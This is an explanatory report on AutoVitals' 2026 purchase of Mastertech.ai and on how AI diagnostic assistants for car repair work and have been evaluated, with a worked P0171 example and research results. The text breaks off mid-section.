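# AutoVitals' acquisition of Mastertech.ai and the use of AI diagnosis in independent repair shops

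## The two companies and the July 2026 deal

AutoVitals is a San Diego company that sells software to independent repair shops, which are garages outside carmakers' dealer networks. In July 2026 it announced it had bought Mastertech.ai, a younger company whose software uses artificial intelligence to help those shops diagnose cars, find overdue maintenance and write estimates. AutoVitals (2026) presented the purchase as a step towards using AI in every part of a shop's working day, and said shops would soon be able to use Mastertech.ai's features within AutoVitals' software.

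Nearly all the public information about the deal comes from AutoVitals, which has a product to sell, and some of it is vague. But the reason for the purchase is fairly clear to anyone who knows how a repair shop handles a car from booking to payment.

### One visit to the shop

Suppose a driver's check-engine light comes on and she books an appointment on her repair shop's website. If the shop uses AutoVitals' scheduler, the software takes the booking and emails or texts her a confirmation and a reminder. AutoVitals changed the look of both messages in December 2025, according to its *2025 Release Notes* (2025). The booking also has to reach the shop management system, the separate program where the shop keeps its customer and repair records, prices and invoices.

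AutoVitals works alongside that program and must exchange data with it, and how well this works depends on which system the shop runs. Advisors using one system, Tekmetric, had to retype every AutoVitals booking until October 2025, when AutoVitals (2025) announced that its software would write appointments directly to Tekmetric's calendar. According to the 2024 version of AutoVitals' *Integrations* page, data moved in only one direction between AutoVitals and another system, AutoFluent. These connections matter to the Mastertech.ai deal because the first part of Mastertech.ai to appear inside AutoVitals works with only two shop management systems.

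On the day, a service advisor, who handles customers, estimates and approvals, checks the car in. The advisor first opens a repair order, the shop's record of the job. By the end of the visit, it should list the customer's concern, the cause the technician found, the correction, and the parts and labor used. For now it holds her complaint, the odometer reading and the VIN, a 17-character vehicle identification number unique to the car. A 2017 Audi A3 could have any of several engines, and the VIN identifies which one. AutoVitals (2020) advertised that, for shops using the Protractor management system, its software could update the work order with the mileage, the VIN and any notes the technician or advisor had changed.

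Mastertech.ai can already be of use at this point, before anyone has lifted the hood. It compares the carmaker's maintenance schedule with the car's past, as far as the shop's own records and the vehicle-history company CARFAX know it, and lists what looks overdue. AutoVitals names these check-in recommendations among the benefits for service advisors. (The trade calls the carmaker the OEM, for original equipment manufacturer, so the schedule is an "OEM schedule" in most of the sales material.)

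Next, a technician inspects the car, using a tablet to work through a checklist and add photos and notes. This digital vehicle inspection has long been central to what AutoVitals sells. The results appear on the advisor's screen, called Today's Vehicle Page, which has a tile for each repair order. For example, the technician might find thin brake pads and type "cracked" next to the serpentine belt on the checklist. This long belt drives the alternator and other accessories.

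To find out why the warning light is on, the technician plugs in a scan tool and reads a diagnostic trouble code, which the car's computer stores when a reading goes out of range. The code identifies a symptom but often not the failed part. For example, if the computer reports too much air in the fuel mixture, the cause could be a split hose, a bad sensor or a weak fuel pump. The technician then has to run tests, and to do that well needs the carmaker's procedures, wiring diagrams and any technical service bulletins, which describe known recurring problems and their repairs. AutoVitals' own tools offered little for this stage beyond links to outside suppliers of repair information such as ALLDATA. Mastertech.ai is used mainly at this stage. A technician can ask a question in ordinary language, and the software searches the carmakers' documents and past repair orders from shops in Shop Connect,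 a program for sharing such records with the identifying details removed. The most valuable of those records contain a confirmed fix, which is a repair that a shop has recorded as having cured the fault.

The advisor prices the work using a labor guide, which lists standard times for each repair. Many routine jobs are also stored in the management system as ready-made packages called "canned jobs." On Protractor, AutoVitals could show the advisor these packages and add one to the repair order with a click. The advisor can also add work the technician missed, such as a wheel alignment to go with new steering parts, an example AutoVitals gave in 2020. Mastertech.ai is designed to catch such omissions automatically by drafting estimates from past repair orders and suggesting services that shops commonly sell together. This is useful for catching a forgotten alignment, but a particular car may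 not need both services just because shops often sell them together.

The advisor then sends the customer the inspection report, with photos and recommended work, for her approval. Since February 2026, AutoVitals has had its own AI feature for this step, Otto Notes, which turns a technician's shorthand into something a car owner can follow. In AutoVitals' (2026) example, the software expands the single word "cracked", entered for a belt, into an explanation of what the belt does, why cracks matter and what could happen if it isn't replaced. The advisor can edit the text, ask for another version or go back to the original. For privacy, the software receives only the note and a few labels from the checklist, with no details of the vehicle or the customer. The explanation therefore describes cracked belts in general, and the customer can learn how bad her own belt is only from the technician's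 note and photo.

Once she approves, the technician does the work and marks each job complete on the tablet, and the shop invoices her. If the light turns on again a week later, the shop has a comeback, a car that returns because the repair did not fix the problem.

If the diagnosis is wrong, nothing in the later steps would catch the error. The advisor prices the wrong part, the rewritten note clearly explains why the customer should replace it, and the customer approves the repair. AutoVitals built its business on those later steps and on the inspection that comes before diagnosis. By buying Mastertech.ai, it has added diagnosis, on which the later steps depend.

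### AutoVitals before the purchase

Uwe Kleinschmidt founded AutoVitals, and by 2019 the company was selling most of what it sells now: inspections, workflow screens, shop websites and marketing. On October 31 of that year, AutoVitals (2019) announced an investment by Tritium Partners, a private equity firm, without giving the amount. Jon Belmonte, who had run the software company Active Network, became chief executive, and Kleinschmidt became chief innovation officer. Belmonte said at the time that he meant to grow the company partly through acquisitions.

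In the same release, AutoVitals claimed that its products often raised a shop's annual revenue by 25 to 100 percent. It did not say how many shops it had looked at, or how it had separated the effect of the software from everything else a growing shop does. AutoVitals repeated the figure, still without support, in its release on the purchase of BayIQ, a Phoenix company that ran loyalty programs and automated marketing for tire and repair shops. Vehicle Service Pros' *AutoVitals acquires loyalty marketing software provider BayIQ* (2021) reported in January that this was AutoVitals' first acquisition since the Tritium funding.

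AutoVitals' earlier deal with BayIQ is the closest precedent for the Mastertech.ai deal. BayIQ's chief executive, Jennifer Thronson, stayed on and later became AutoVitals' chief operating officer. In 2021 AutoVitals promised that every member of the BayIQ team would remain with the combined company, but it made no such promise about Mastertech.ai's staff in 2026.

AutoVitals' own AI work became public with Otto Notes, which AutoVitals (2026) launched on February 10 with the stated aim of getting more repair work approved. A month later it released a second writing tool, Otto Campaigns, which drafts marketing text messages from a short description. AutoVitals had trained Otto on its own educational videos about some fifty common services. That training is enough to explain a worn belt to a car owner, but it doesn't help a technician diagnose an intermittent electrical fault. To build a diagnostic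 product, AutoVitals would have had to license carmakers' documents and collect repair records almost from scratch, and Mastertech.ai already had both.

On March 10, four months before the acquisition, AutoVitals (2026) named Stephen Kriter chairman and chief executive. He had spent more than 20 years in automotive technology, at companies including ADP, Solera, Audatex and Hollander, and had most recently run Neon One, which makes software for nonprofits. On August 4 AutoVitals (2026) appointed Nolan Martin chief product officer, to lead product strategy and the roadmap. Martin's background is in customer-relationship, payment and website software, so the automotive diagnostic experience has to come from others at the company. Thronson moved to chief revenue officer, Cory Berg became chief technology officer and Ron Schooler stayed as chief financial officer.

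### Mastertech.ai

Linda Gray and David Forman founded Mastertech.ai, with Gray as chief executive. Forman had spent 20 years in the repair trade as a shop owner and ASE Master Technician, a qualification earned by passing a series of exams from the industry's certifying body. They developed the business in Founder University, a course for new founders run by the investment firm LAUNCH. LAUNCH's *Investment Spotlight* (2024) reports that during the program they interviewed a dozen shops about their problems, finished a first working version and signed their first customer.

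LAUNCH promoted the product by arguing that shops often misdiagnose cars because technicians may face up to 60,000 different vehicle models and qualified people are scarce. In the first version, a technician scanned the VIN, then either looked up a procedure or specification or typed in the customer's complaint, and a chat gave step-by-step guidance. The guidance drew on the manufacturer's specifications and was more detailed for beginners than for experienced technicians.

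Gray pitched the company in April 2024 on the podcast This Week in Startups, in the episode *Startup pitch competition! Jason invests $25K into one of three founders* (2024). "Jason" is Jason Calacanis, the podcast's host and the investor behind LAUNCH. The episode page omits the winner, but LAUNCH names Mastertech.ai as a company Calacanis decided to invest in on that episode. LAUNCH gives the amount as $125,000, rather than the $25,000 in the episode title.

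The two figures cannot both describe one check. Mastertech.ai may have won $25,000 on the show and received another $100,000 afterwards, since investors often add to a small first stake, but an error on either page would explain the difference just as well. It can safely be said that the company won at least $25,000 on the show and that its investor counted $125,000. Either way, it was a very small company in the spring of 2024.

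Mastertech.ai released its app for repair shops on May 1, 2024, and planned to release a second in June for car owners who do their own maintenance. The podcast page likewise describes a product for technicians and "DIYers". Two years later, AutoVitals' description of Mastertech.ai mentions only repair shops. The other audience still appears in AutoVitals' *Mastertech.ai Platform and Shop Connect Terms of Use* (2026), which promises never to pass shops' shared repair data to "the DIY community".

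The shop product also expanded from helping technicians to helping service advisors. The 2024 version looked up procedures and talked technicians through faults. By the time of the sale, Mastertech.ai also read the shop's own history and CARFAX records, flagged overdue services and helped build estimates. AutoVitals now puts these newer functions first, although the headlines are about AI diagnosis. On its product page, the company invites shops to a demonstration of how Mastertech.ai can help them "sell more overdue services", and mentions faster diagnosis after that.

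### What AutoVitals bought, and what it has not disclosed

AutoVitals described the deal as an acquisition of the company but did not say whether it bought the shares or only the software, contracts and data. According to the terms of use that took effect on July 15, 2026, AutoVitals owns and operates both the Mastertech.ai platform and Shop Connect.

Gray joined AutoVitals to help guide product strategy and combine the two products. AutoVitals did not give her a title in the announcement, and she is not on the list of executives it published in August, when Martin took charge of product strategy. Presumably she advises or reports to him. The announcement does not mention Forman, the co-founder with the workshop experience, so it is unclear whether Forman also joined AutoVitals.

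AutoVitals did not disclose the price of the deal. It also gave no employee or customer numbers in the July announcement, its questions and answers for shops or the August release. Buyers of small private companies rarely publish a price, so its absence means little. The missing customer count matters more for judging the product, because Mastertech.ai's diagnostic help relies partly on repair orders from participating shops. AutoVitals calls that collection "a growing database" but does not give its size. A few dozen shops would produce few records of any one fault on a given model, while a few thousand could produce many. Gray said that the deal would bring the technology to "significantly more shops", which implies that AutoVitals has many more customers than Mastertech.ai had but gives no figure for either company.

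Shops that already use Mastertech.ai can continue without interruption, and neither company's customers have to adopt the other's product. According to the announcement, Mastertech.ai "will continue to operate as it does today" while the integration work begins, with no date given for when that might change. AutoVitals has not promised how long Mastertech.ai will remain available as a separate product once the two are fully integrated, or that its price will stay the same.

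The new features will cost AutoVitals' own customers extra. The July announcement calls them an "optional enhancement", and the product page calls them an "optional paid add-on" but gives no price. Otto Notes, by contrast, came at no additional charge with three of AutoVitals' packages, although a footnote to its release reserves the right to raise the price of any product on reasonable notice. The difference makes commercial sense because an AI feature that rewords a note is cheap to supply, whereas Mastertech.ai depends on licensed documents from a long list of carmakers.

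### March or July?

AutoVitals' two announcements of the deal have different dates. AutoVitals (2026) issued a release through ACCESS Newswire dated July 10, 2026, but the announcement on its own website is dated March 10. The March date was already on the page on July 11, one day after the wire release, so it was not a later change (AutoVitals, 2026).

March 10 is also the date of the release on Kriter's appointment, and the two texts open with the same words, from "San Diego, CA" through the description of the company. Most likely someone wrote the July announcement over the March one and forgot to change the dateline. July also fits the new terms of use, which took effect five days after the wire release, and AutoVitals' August 4 text, which introduced the acquisition with the words "most recently". The companies could have signed in March and kept quiet for four months, but the Kriter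 release does not hint at a purchase, and AutoVitals has published no signing or closing date. July 10 is the date to use for the announcement.

### How far the integration has come

AutoVitals' stated goal is to bring everything Mastertech.ai does into its own platform. As of August 24, 2026, the two were not yet integrated, according to AutoVitals' product page, which gave no launch date but outlined two phases. The first would "likely" cover carmakers' service information, CARFAX history and recommendations for overdue maintenance. The second would add help with diagnosis, parts and labor.

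AutoVitals released the first piece in September, when it added a Mastertech tab to the repair order on Today's Vehicle Page, according to its *2026 Release Notes* (2026). The tab sits next to those for the work order, the service history and the inspection reports. It contains Mastertech.ai's vehicle chat, which AutoVitals describes as diagnostics, although the plan had led shops to expect diagnostics in the second phase. The tab appears automatically once a repair order has both a number and a VIN. This suggests that the chat takes the car's identity from the repair order so that the technician does not have to enter it again, though AutoVitals does not say this explicitly.

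The tab is more likely a quick first step outside the two phases than a sign that AutoVitals changed its mind about their order. AutoVitals seems to have placed the existing chat in a window inside its own product while the deeper work continues. The tab's short description supports this reading because it mentions no way to move an answer from the chat into the estimate or the inspection report, where a joined product would save an advisor the most time. The chat may also deliver some of the first phase's service information, since Mastertech.ai's tools for technicians already search carmakers' documents in ordinary language. That reasoning does not extend to the CARFAX history or the overdue-maintenance recommendations, and as of November 29 AutoVitals had listed no further Mastertech.ai feature in its release notes.

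The tab is also limited to AutoVitals customers that use both products and run either Protractor or Shop-Ware as their management system. AutoVitals can write bookings into the calendar of a shop on Tekmetric, but if that shop also pays for Mastertech.ai, it has to open that program separately.

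## Looking up repair information and diagnosing a fault

Suppose the code in the driver's car is P0171. This code means the fuel mixture is too lean, with too much air for the amount of fuel, and the engine's computer has been adding fuel to compensate. The technician opens Mastertech.ai's chat and types, "P0171, rough idle, where do I start?"

This kind of software first needs the car's VIN, or at least its year, make, model and engine, because wiring, part numbers and procedures depend on the engine. It then has to work out what kind of question the user is asking, because a diagnosis requires different sources from a torque figure or the price of a part. It also has to pick out the details to search with, here the code and the rough idle, before it can search the right source. A language model, the kind of AI that generates text, then writes the reply from the search results.

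Engineers call the last two steps retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. A language model could also answer from its training alone, but that information may be out of date or apply to another engine, and the answer would read just as smoothly. With retrieval, the technician can at least open the page behind the answer. But if the software has the wrong engine or misinterprets the question in the earlier steps, the search returns real manual pages that have nothing to do with the fault, and the reply still looks well sourced.

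### What AutoVitals has said about Mastertech.ai

AutoVitals has said a fair amount about what Mastertech.ai searches but very little about how the search works. Its product page lists carmakers' procedures, specifications, fluids, wiring diagrams, maintenance schedules and service bulletins, along with labor guides from the publisher MOTOR. It also lists test plans, which are the carmaker's sequences of checks for individual trouble codes. For the technician with P0171, the test plan may well be the most useful document. Mastertech.ai also searches repair orders from participating shops. AutoVitals says the software helps technicians navigate wiring diagrams and can search bulletins whose text is inside images and PDFs.

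AutoVitals has not named the language model Mastertech.ai uses, explained how the software resolves conflicts between a manual and a past repair, or released any test results. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mastertech.ai handles the steps one by one or leaves several of them to a single model. Predii, another automotive software company, has described its own system in some detail, and its account is the best documented example of how such a design can work.

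### How Predii sorts questions

*Domain-Specific Query Understanding for Automotive Applications* (Motiyani, Kumar and Kasturi, 2026) divides the questions that reach Predii's assistant into eight categories. Seven have their own search tool, and the eighth is for everything else. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

| Category | What the technician gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service bulletins | The carmaker's notices on known problems | Is there a bulletin on spark plug fouling? |
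| Recalls and complaints | Safety recalls and owners' complaints from government records | Any recalls for spark plug misfires? |
| Technical documents | Procedures and specifications from the service manual | What is the torque for the spark plugs? |
| Diagnostic insights | Possible causes and repairs for a symptom | Rough idle and stalling: what could it be? |
| Parts catalog | Part numbers, prices and pictures | Part number and price for spark plugs? |
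| Parts for a repair | Everything needed for one repair | What parts do I need to replace the plugs? |
| Parts for a service | Everything needed for routine maintenance | What parts for the 30,000-mile service? |
| Others | Nothing specific: the question is vague or out of scope | What are the drawbacks of aftermarket pads? |

Spark plugs come up in five of the eight examples, so the name of the part is a poor guide to what the technician wants. Small words can matter more. In Predii's scheme, adding "how to" to "replace brake pads" for a 2015 Corolla changes the request from one for parts to one for the procedure. The parts tool needs the component and the action, "replace", while the manual tool needs the vehicle system and whether the technician wants a procedure or a specification.

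A technician who wants a procedure and gets a parts list will notice at once and ask again. Mistakes that are harder to notice cause more trouble. If a question about a rough idle goes to the bulletin tool, the technician may get a real bulletin about a different cause of rough idling and spend an hour on it. The distinction between the two brake-pad questions is also partly a convention. A service advisor who types "replace brake pads" probably wants parts and prices, but a technician who has already taken the wheel off may want the procedure.

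Predii first tried using a language model to sort each question into a category and extract the details in one step. The model received the question with a description of every tool, examples for each, and the details each one required. Predii tested this with two of Meta's Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 8 billion.

In the two-step version, a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, sorts the questions. It turns each question into a list of numbers instead of writing text. In training, it learned to place questions from the same category close together and questions from different categories far apart, which took only 17 to 20 examples per category. After this model picks a category, the software fetches a short set of instructions for it. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model then uses those instructions to extract the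 details, without processing descriptions of the other tools.

Predii tested the sorting on 201 questions written by hand, 280 that a larger Llama model generated in the same style, and 130 generated to be tricky. It tested the extraction of details on 216 hand-labeled examples.

| | One step, smaller model | One step, larger model | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category, 201 handwritten questions | 88.0% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
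| Right category, 280 generated questions | 88.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Right category, 130 tricky questions | 86.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Right details, 216 examples | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Average time | 0.85 seconds | 1.50 seconds | 0.53 seconds |

On the handwritten questions, the two-step system made about 6 sorting mistakes, while the smaller one-step model made 24. On the tricky questions, where sorting is hard, it beat the larger one-step model by only two questions out of 130. Predii also tried training the smaller Llama model to do both jobs at once, but accuracy on the handwritten questions fell to between 63 and 66 percent and the time rose above two seconds. Adding about 6,000 generated examples did not help.

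The figures for the two-step system probably overstate its accuracy a little. Predii compared five versions of the training examples on the same 201 questions that produced the 97 percent figure for sorting. The 216 examples used to test extraction came from the set Predii had used to generate its training data, and an AI model marked the results. Even if sorting is right 97 percent of the time and extraction 98 percent, both would be right only about 95 percent of the time, assuming their errors are unrelated. About one question in twenty would then go wrong before the search began, or about one in eleven of the tricky questions.

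Motiyani and colleagues acknowledge that a sorting mistake carries over into the extraction and that the system has no fallback when the sorting is uncertain. The system also can't reliably recognize questions that are ambiguous or fit none of the tools, although "others" exists for that purpose. A simple remedy would be to ask the user, "Do you want the parts or the procedure?"

Predii's system also looks for the make, model and year in the question but has no field for the engine, which is a serious gap for models sold with a choice of engines. Inside AutoVitals, Mastertech.ai's chat probably takes the VIN from the repair order, which would avoid this problem.

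Predii's percentages measure only how often a question reached the right tool with the right details, not whether the answer was correct or the car got the right repair.

### Finding the right page

After the software identifies where to look, it still has to find the right page. Keyword searches work badly in repair manuals because manufacturers use different words for the same thing. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a part that one aircraft maker calls a washer and another calls a spacer. Searching for a common word such as "bolt" returns far too many results. The paper cites earlier research in which aircraft technicians spent 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information, and some started work without reading the manual properly because finding the passage took too long.

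Their own system searches by meaning, using pictures of the pages. It divides each page of a 961-page Cessna manual into small patches and converts each patch, and each word of the question, into numbers. For each word, it finds the best-matching patch on a page, then adds up those matches to score the page. The five highest-scoring pages go to a language model, which writes the answer. In a test with 400 questions, the right page was among the top five 93 percent of the time. The search took about 12 seconds on average and the answer another 5, at a cost of less than one cent.

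Another AI model wrote those questions from the manual, though two researchers and two certified technicians checked them. Questions written that way tend to share the manual's vocabulary, and a hurried technician's questions may not. The system also had only one manual to search, whereas a repair shop sees dozens of makes and models. Still, 17 seconds is much less time than it takes to leaf through a manual. Compared with 17 seconds, the third of a second Predii saved on sorting is something a technician will hardly notice, though it matters to a company serving thousands of users at once.

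Many service bulletins are also hard to search because they exist only as images. The usual solution is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into searchable text. Ha and colleagues instead searched the page images directly. Mastertech.ai appears to use OCR.

OCR can read nearly every letter correctly and still lose the meaning. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested ten OCR systems on 570 difficult business documents. In one contract, someone had crossed out a 90-day deadline and written 60 days. The OCR output included both numbers but not the crossing-out, and the language model's answer based on it attributed the two deadlines to bad drafting. On documents where color, underlining or crossing-out carried meaning, the systems scored about 83 percent for reading the text, but answers based on that text were right only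 about 53 percent of the time. The systems also did poorly on tables that ran over two pages.

Bulletins are full of tables, and a bulletin that replaces an old part number with a new one could go wrong in the same way as the contract. OCR quality also affects whether a search finds the bulletin at all. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) found that better transcription alone closed most of the performance gap that earlier researchers had blamed on the search method. AutoVitals says Mastertech.ai can find text inside bulletin images. This is useful if the transcription is good, but the company has published nothing on its quality. It is sensible for technicians to use the search to find the bulletin and then read the numbers from the original image.

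Diagrams are harder still, because much of their meaning lies in lines and positions. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Predii and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, using drawings from military service manuals in which each part of an assembly has a number. Ordinary OCR recovered about 1 percent of the numbered parts, while four AI models that can interpret images recovered between 61 and 87 percent. An expert also wrote 60 questions about 12 of the diagrams, and the models' answers averaged between 2.6 and 3.2 points out of 5. The models often found the right area of the drawing but got a quantity or a part designation wrong.

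These results are only loosely relevant to Mastertech.ai's help with wiring diagrams, because fewer than 5 percent of the drawings in the collection were wiring diagrams and stronger models have come out since. Still, software that names the wrong signal pin for an airflow sensor can send the technician to test the wrong wire, and that mistake is harder to notice than being shown the wrong diagram. Kumar and colleagues advise against using such models on engineering documents without human oversight.

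### What past repairs can add

A manual can explain how to test for an air leak, but it won't include how often the intake hose splits on a particular engine, which past repairs can show. On the podcast Gain Traction, Mastertech.ai's Linda Gray, a former principal engineer at Microsoft, said the core of the product is finding patterns in a shop's old repair orders and pointing technicians to the most likely causes. A new technician can then use what the shop's best technician worked out years ago.

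Shop Connect extends the idea from one shop to many. According to AutoVitals' terms of use, a shared record contains a summary of the concern, cause and correction, the car's year, make, model and engine, and the parts and labor. AutoVitals removes the VIN, the names of the customer, shop and staff, and the invoice amounts. The technician diagnosing the P0171 code could in principle see what fixed it on the same engine in dozens of other shops.

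AutoVitals calls this "confirmed repair data" but does not explain what confirms a repair. The fields listed in the terms include no test results, no mileage and nothing about whether the car came back. The correction on a repair order mainly records what the shop did. If a technician replaces an airflow sensor but actually fixes the fault by pushing a loose hose back into place during reassembly, the warning light stays off and the order lists the new sensor as the fix. If a repair fails and the customer goes to another garage, the first shop's record looks the same as one for a successful repair. Before removing the VINs, AutoVitals could use them to look for returning cars, but it has not said that it does.

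A recorded complaint may also not match the repair. Khodadadi, Ghandiparsi and Chuah (2021), in *A Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning based Model*, used 100,000 service calls to a truck fleet company, collected over ten years. After each job, someone had marked whether the complaint matched the work done. Some complaints were too vague to use, such as "unit failed", and others pointed to a different problem because the customer had been misleading or the technician had got the diagnosis wrong. The researchers removed both kinds before training their system to sort the remaining calls, and the sorting became considerably more accurate. Developers who build diagnostic tools on repair orders need to filter their data in the same way.

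Some faults are too rare to diagnose by looking up old repairs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a 2026 paper on self-driving haulage trucks, says the trucks' failures are too varied and rare to solve by looking up old tickets. The method suits an ordinary car with a common code much better. An intermittent electrical fault on a model the shop sees twice a year is closer to the trucks' failures, and the technician is likely to get more from the carmaker's test plan.

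### Why the commonest repair is not a diagnosis

Even with a perfect set of records, the technician would still have work to do. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cause was a leak in the air intake in 45 percent of past orders for P0171 on this engine, a faulty airflow sensor in 30 percent, and something else, such as a weak fuel pump, in 25 percent.

A leak lets in air that the sensor doesn't measure, so the computer supplies too little fuel. A faulty sensor can have the same effect if it reports less air than is flowing past it, and so can a weak pump that delivers too little fuel.

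An intake leak is the most common cause, but a technician who went straight to fixing one would be wrong in 55 cars out of 100. Even when there is a leak, the technician still has to find which part to replace, because the air could be getting in through any of several hoses and gaskets.

So the technician does a smoke test, pumping smoke into the intake and watching for it to escape. Suppose the test misses 10 percent of real leaks and correctly finds nothing in 95 percent of cars without one. In this car, no smoke comes out.

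It is easiest to see what follows by imagining 2,000 cars with this code, each with a single cause.

| Cause | Cars with this cause | Cars where the smoke test finds nothing | Share of those cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake leak | 900 | 90 | 8% |
| Airflow sensor | 600 | 570 | 50% |
| Something else | 500 | 475 | 42% |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,135 | 100% |

The technician's car is one of the 1,135, and only 90 of those have a leak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result. It multiplies the earlier probability of each cause by the chance of seeing this test result if that cause were the true one, and then divides by the total for all the causes:

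P(leak, given no smoke) = (0.45 × 0.10) / (0.45 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.5675 ≈ 8%

After one test, the leak has gone from the most likely cause to the least likely. If smoke had come out, the probability of a leak would have risen to about 94 percent, and the technician would have seen where the leak was.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact counts in the repair orders. If past orders had implied a 70 percent chance of a leak instead of 45 percent, a clean smoke test would still have lowered that to about 20 percent. A shop gains more from one decent test than from a more precise ranking of old repairs. The ranking is useful mainly for choosing the first test.

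The airflow sensor is now the most likely cause, at 50 percent. A technician who ordered a sensor at this point would fit an unnecessary part in half of these cars, so the sensible next step is another measurement. Checking the fuel pressure would show whether the pump is supplying enough fuel, and comparing the sensor's reading with the normal value for that engine speed would test the sensor.

If shops skip these tests and fit whatever the software ranks first, they may also make the repair records less accurate. Some cars will get a sensor and a real repair on the same visit, and the sensor will be counted as part of the fix. The next technician will see an even higher figure for sensors. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Shop Connect, but it could happen in any database of repairs that also guides repairs.

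### What somebody has to measure

The sources that AutoVitals lists for Mastertech.ai do not include live readings from the car, so it seems the technician has to type in the smoke test result, the fuel pressure, the condition of the hoses, and observations such as a hiss under the hood that stops when someone presses on a gasket. Given a clean smoke test, a language model would probably rank the leak lower among the possible causes, but AutoVitals has not said whether Mastertech.ai calculates any probabilities or accounts for how often a test is wrong.

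Competitors are linking repair documents and measurements more closely. In November 2026, Modern Tire Dealer's *SEMA Show* (2026) reported that Autel, which makes scan tools, was connecting its diagnostic software to ALLDATA's repair information on some of its tablets. ALLDATA's *Everything You Need to Diagnose Faster & More Accurately* says the company's own diagnostic product pairs a ranked list of probable causes with short tests to confirm or rule them out. The tests are needed because a ranking alone, like the 45 percent figure, doesn't confirm the cause.

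In July, the scan-tool maker THINKCAR launched an AI agent called Tyler inside one of its tools and said that Tyler handles the whole diagnosis, from capturing the fault to planning the repair. The press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *THINKCAR Unveils Tyler as the Industry’s First AI Diagnostic Agent* (2026), gives numbers of users and patents but not how often Tyler is right.

A direct connection would save typing and prevent some copying errors. It would also let the software track how the readings change as the engine speeds up, which helps with a lean code because a small air leak usually matters most at idle, while a weak fuel pump tends to show up when the engine is working hard. But a scan tool shows only what the car's sensors report. A wrong reading from a faulty airflow sensor can look like any other number, and no sensor in the car detects a split hose directly. Someone still has to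 connect the smoke machine or the pressure gauge and look at the engine.

AutoVitals' terms also leave the responsibility with the shop. AutoVitals does not guarantee that the information or shared repair data is accurate, and it requires shops to use their own professional judgment. If a shop fits a sensor because it was first on the list and the light comes back on, the shop has to explain that to the customer.

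## Checking the AI's answer before repairing the car

The technician now has a list of likely causes with the airflow sensor at the top and needs to know how far to trust it. There appears to be no independent accuracy test of Mastertech.ai. AutoVitals advertises that the software helps shops "diagnose vehicles faster" and write more accurate estimates, but cites no measurements for either claim.

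Researchers have tested other AI systems on exam questions, car manuals, broken phones, driverless trucks and a simulated espresso machine. These tests don't measure Mastertech.ai's accuracy, but they are useful to a shop because they revealed mistakes, several of which a technician can catch in a few minutes.

### Exam questions

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi (2025) tested a range of small models on 876 practice questions for technicians' ASE exams. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, got 47 percent. The researchers' own 3-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on automotive text, got 45 percent.

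The multiple-choice format makes such scores hard to interpret, and technicians typing in a complaint have no list of possible answers to give the software. After its first stage of training, Hitachi's model picked answer C for 868 of the 876 questions and still scored 24 percent. The researchers then worked the options into the wording of each question and had the models write out an answer instead of choosing a letter. All six models they compared this way did worse, and one fell from 44 to 23 percent.

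ASE (2023) sets the pass mark for most of its entry-level tests for students at 50 to 60 percent. The small models would have failed by that rough standard. But Hitachi wanted models that a company could run on its own computers, and it tested none of the large commercial ones. The strongest models of late 2026 would almost certainly do much better. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can diagnose cars reliably in a shop, because an exam question contains the facts needed to answer it. In a shop, a customer may describe the wrong noise, and a split hose may be out of sight.

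An AI's score is also easier to judge when people have answered the same questions. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about chillers, boilers and other equipment from rules that engineers had written. A typical question gives some abnormal readings and asks what a technician should check. The best of 29 models scored 73.6 percent, while nine practitioners averaged 45 percent in a small trial.

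But when the researchers reversed the conditions in a question so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63 percent of the time. The equivalent in a repair shop would be telling the chat that the smoke test found no leak and still being advised to fix the intake leak.

### Missing warnings and steps in the wrong order

An AI answer can identify the right part and still leave out a warning. To check the fuel pressure on the car with the lean code, the technician may have to open a fuel line. The carmaker's procedure will normally include an instruction to release the pressure first, but a short chat reply might omit it.

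*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to find short questions that make a car-manual assistant leave out a relevant safety warning. Four teams wrote programs that had two hours to produce such questions. The organizers ran the programs against an open-source assistant and one supplied by BMW, using the manuals of two vehicle models. They tried each assistant with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5 Chat. For comparison, they also wrote a simple program that picked warnings at random and asked natural-sounding questions about them.

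The program from the company Exida had the highest failure rate, 57 percent on average. The table shows how often its questions and those of the comparison program led to a missing warning. Each range covers the results for the two manuals.

| Assistant and model | Exida's questions | Comparison program's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, GPT-4o mini | 65–67% | 34–35% |
| Open-source, GPT-5 Chat | 73–88% | 30–38% |
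| BMW, GPT-4o mini | 45% | 23–24% |
| BMW, GPT-5 Chat | 37% | 20–21% |

Error rates in everyday use would be lower, since both programs built their questions around warnings. An AI model marked the answers, and it made some mistakes when the organizers checked it against answers that people had reviewed. The tests also used owner's manuals, with warnings about child seats and cruise control rather than fuel lines. Still, BMW's assistant had the right manual to search and left out the warning for about one in five of even the simpler questions. The newer model made BMW's assistant somewhat safer but had no consistent effect on the open-source one, so the name of the model inside a product is a poor guide to how well the product handles warnings.

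Repair advice can have the same problem. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Specialists with more than ten years' experience wrote reference answers, and a second group checked them. Six models answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded their replies for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety.

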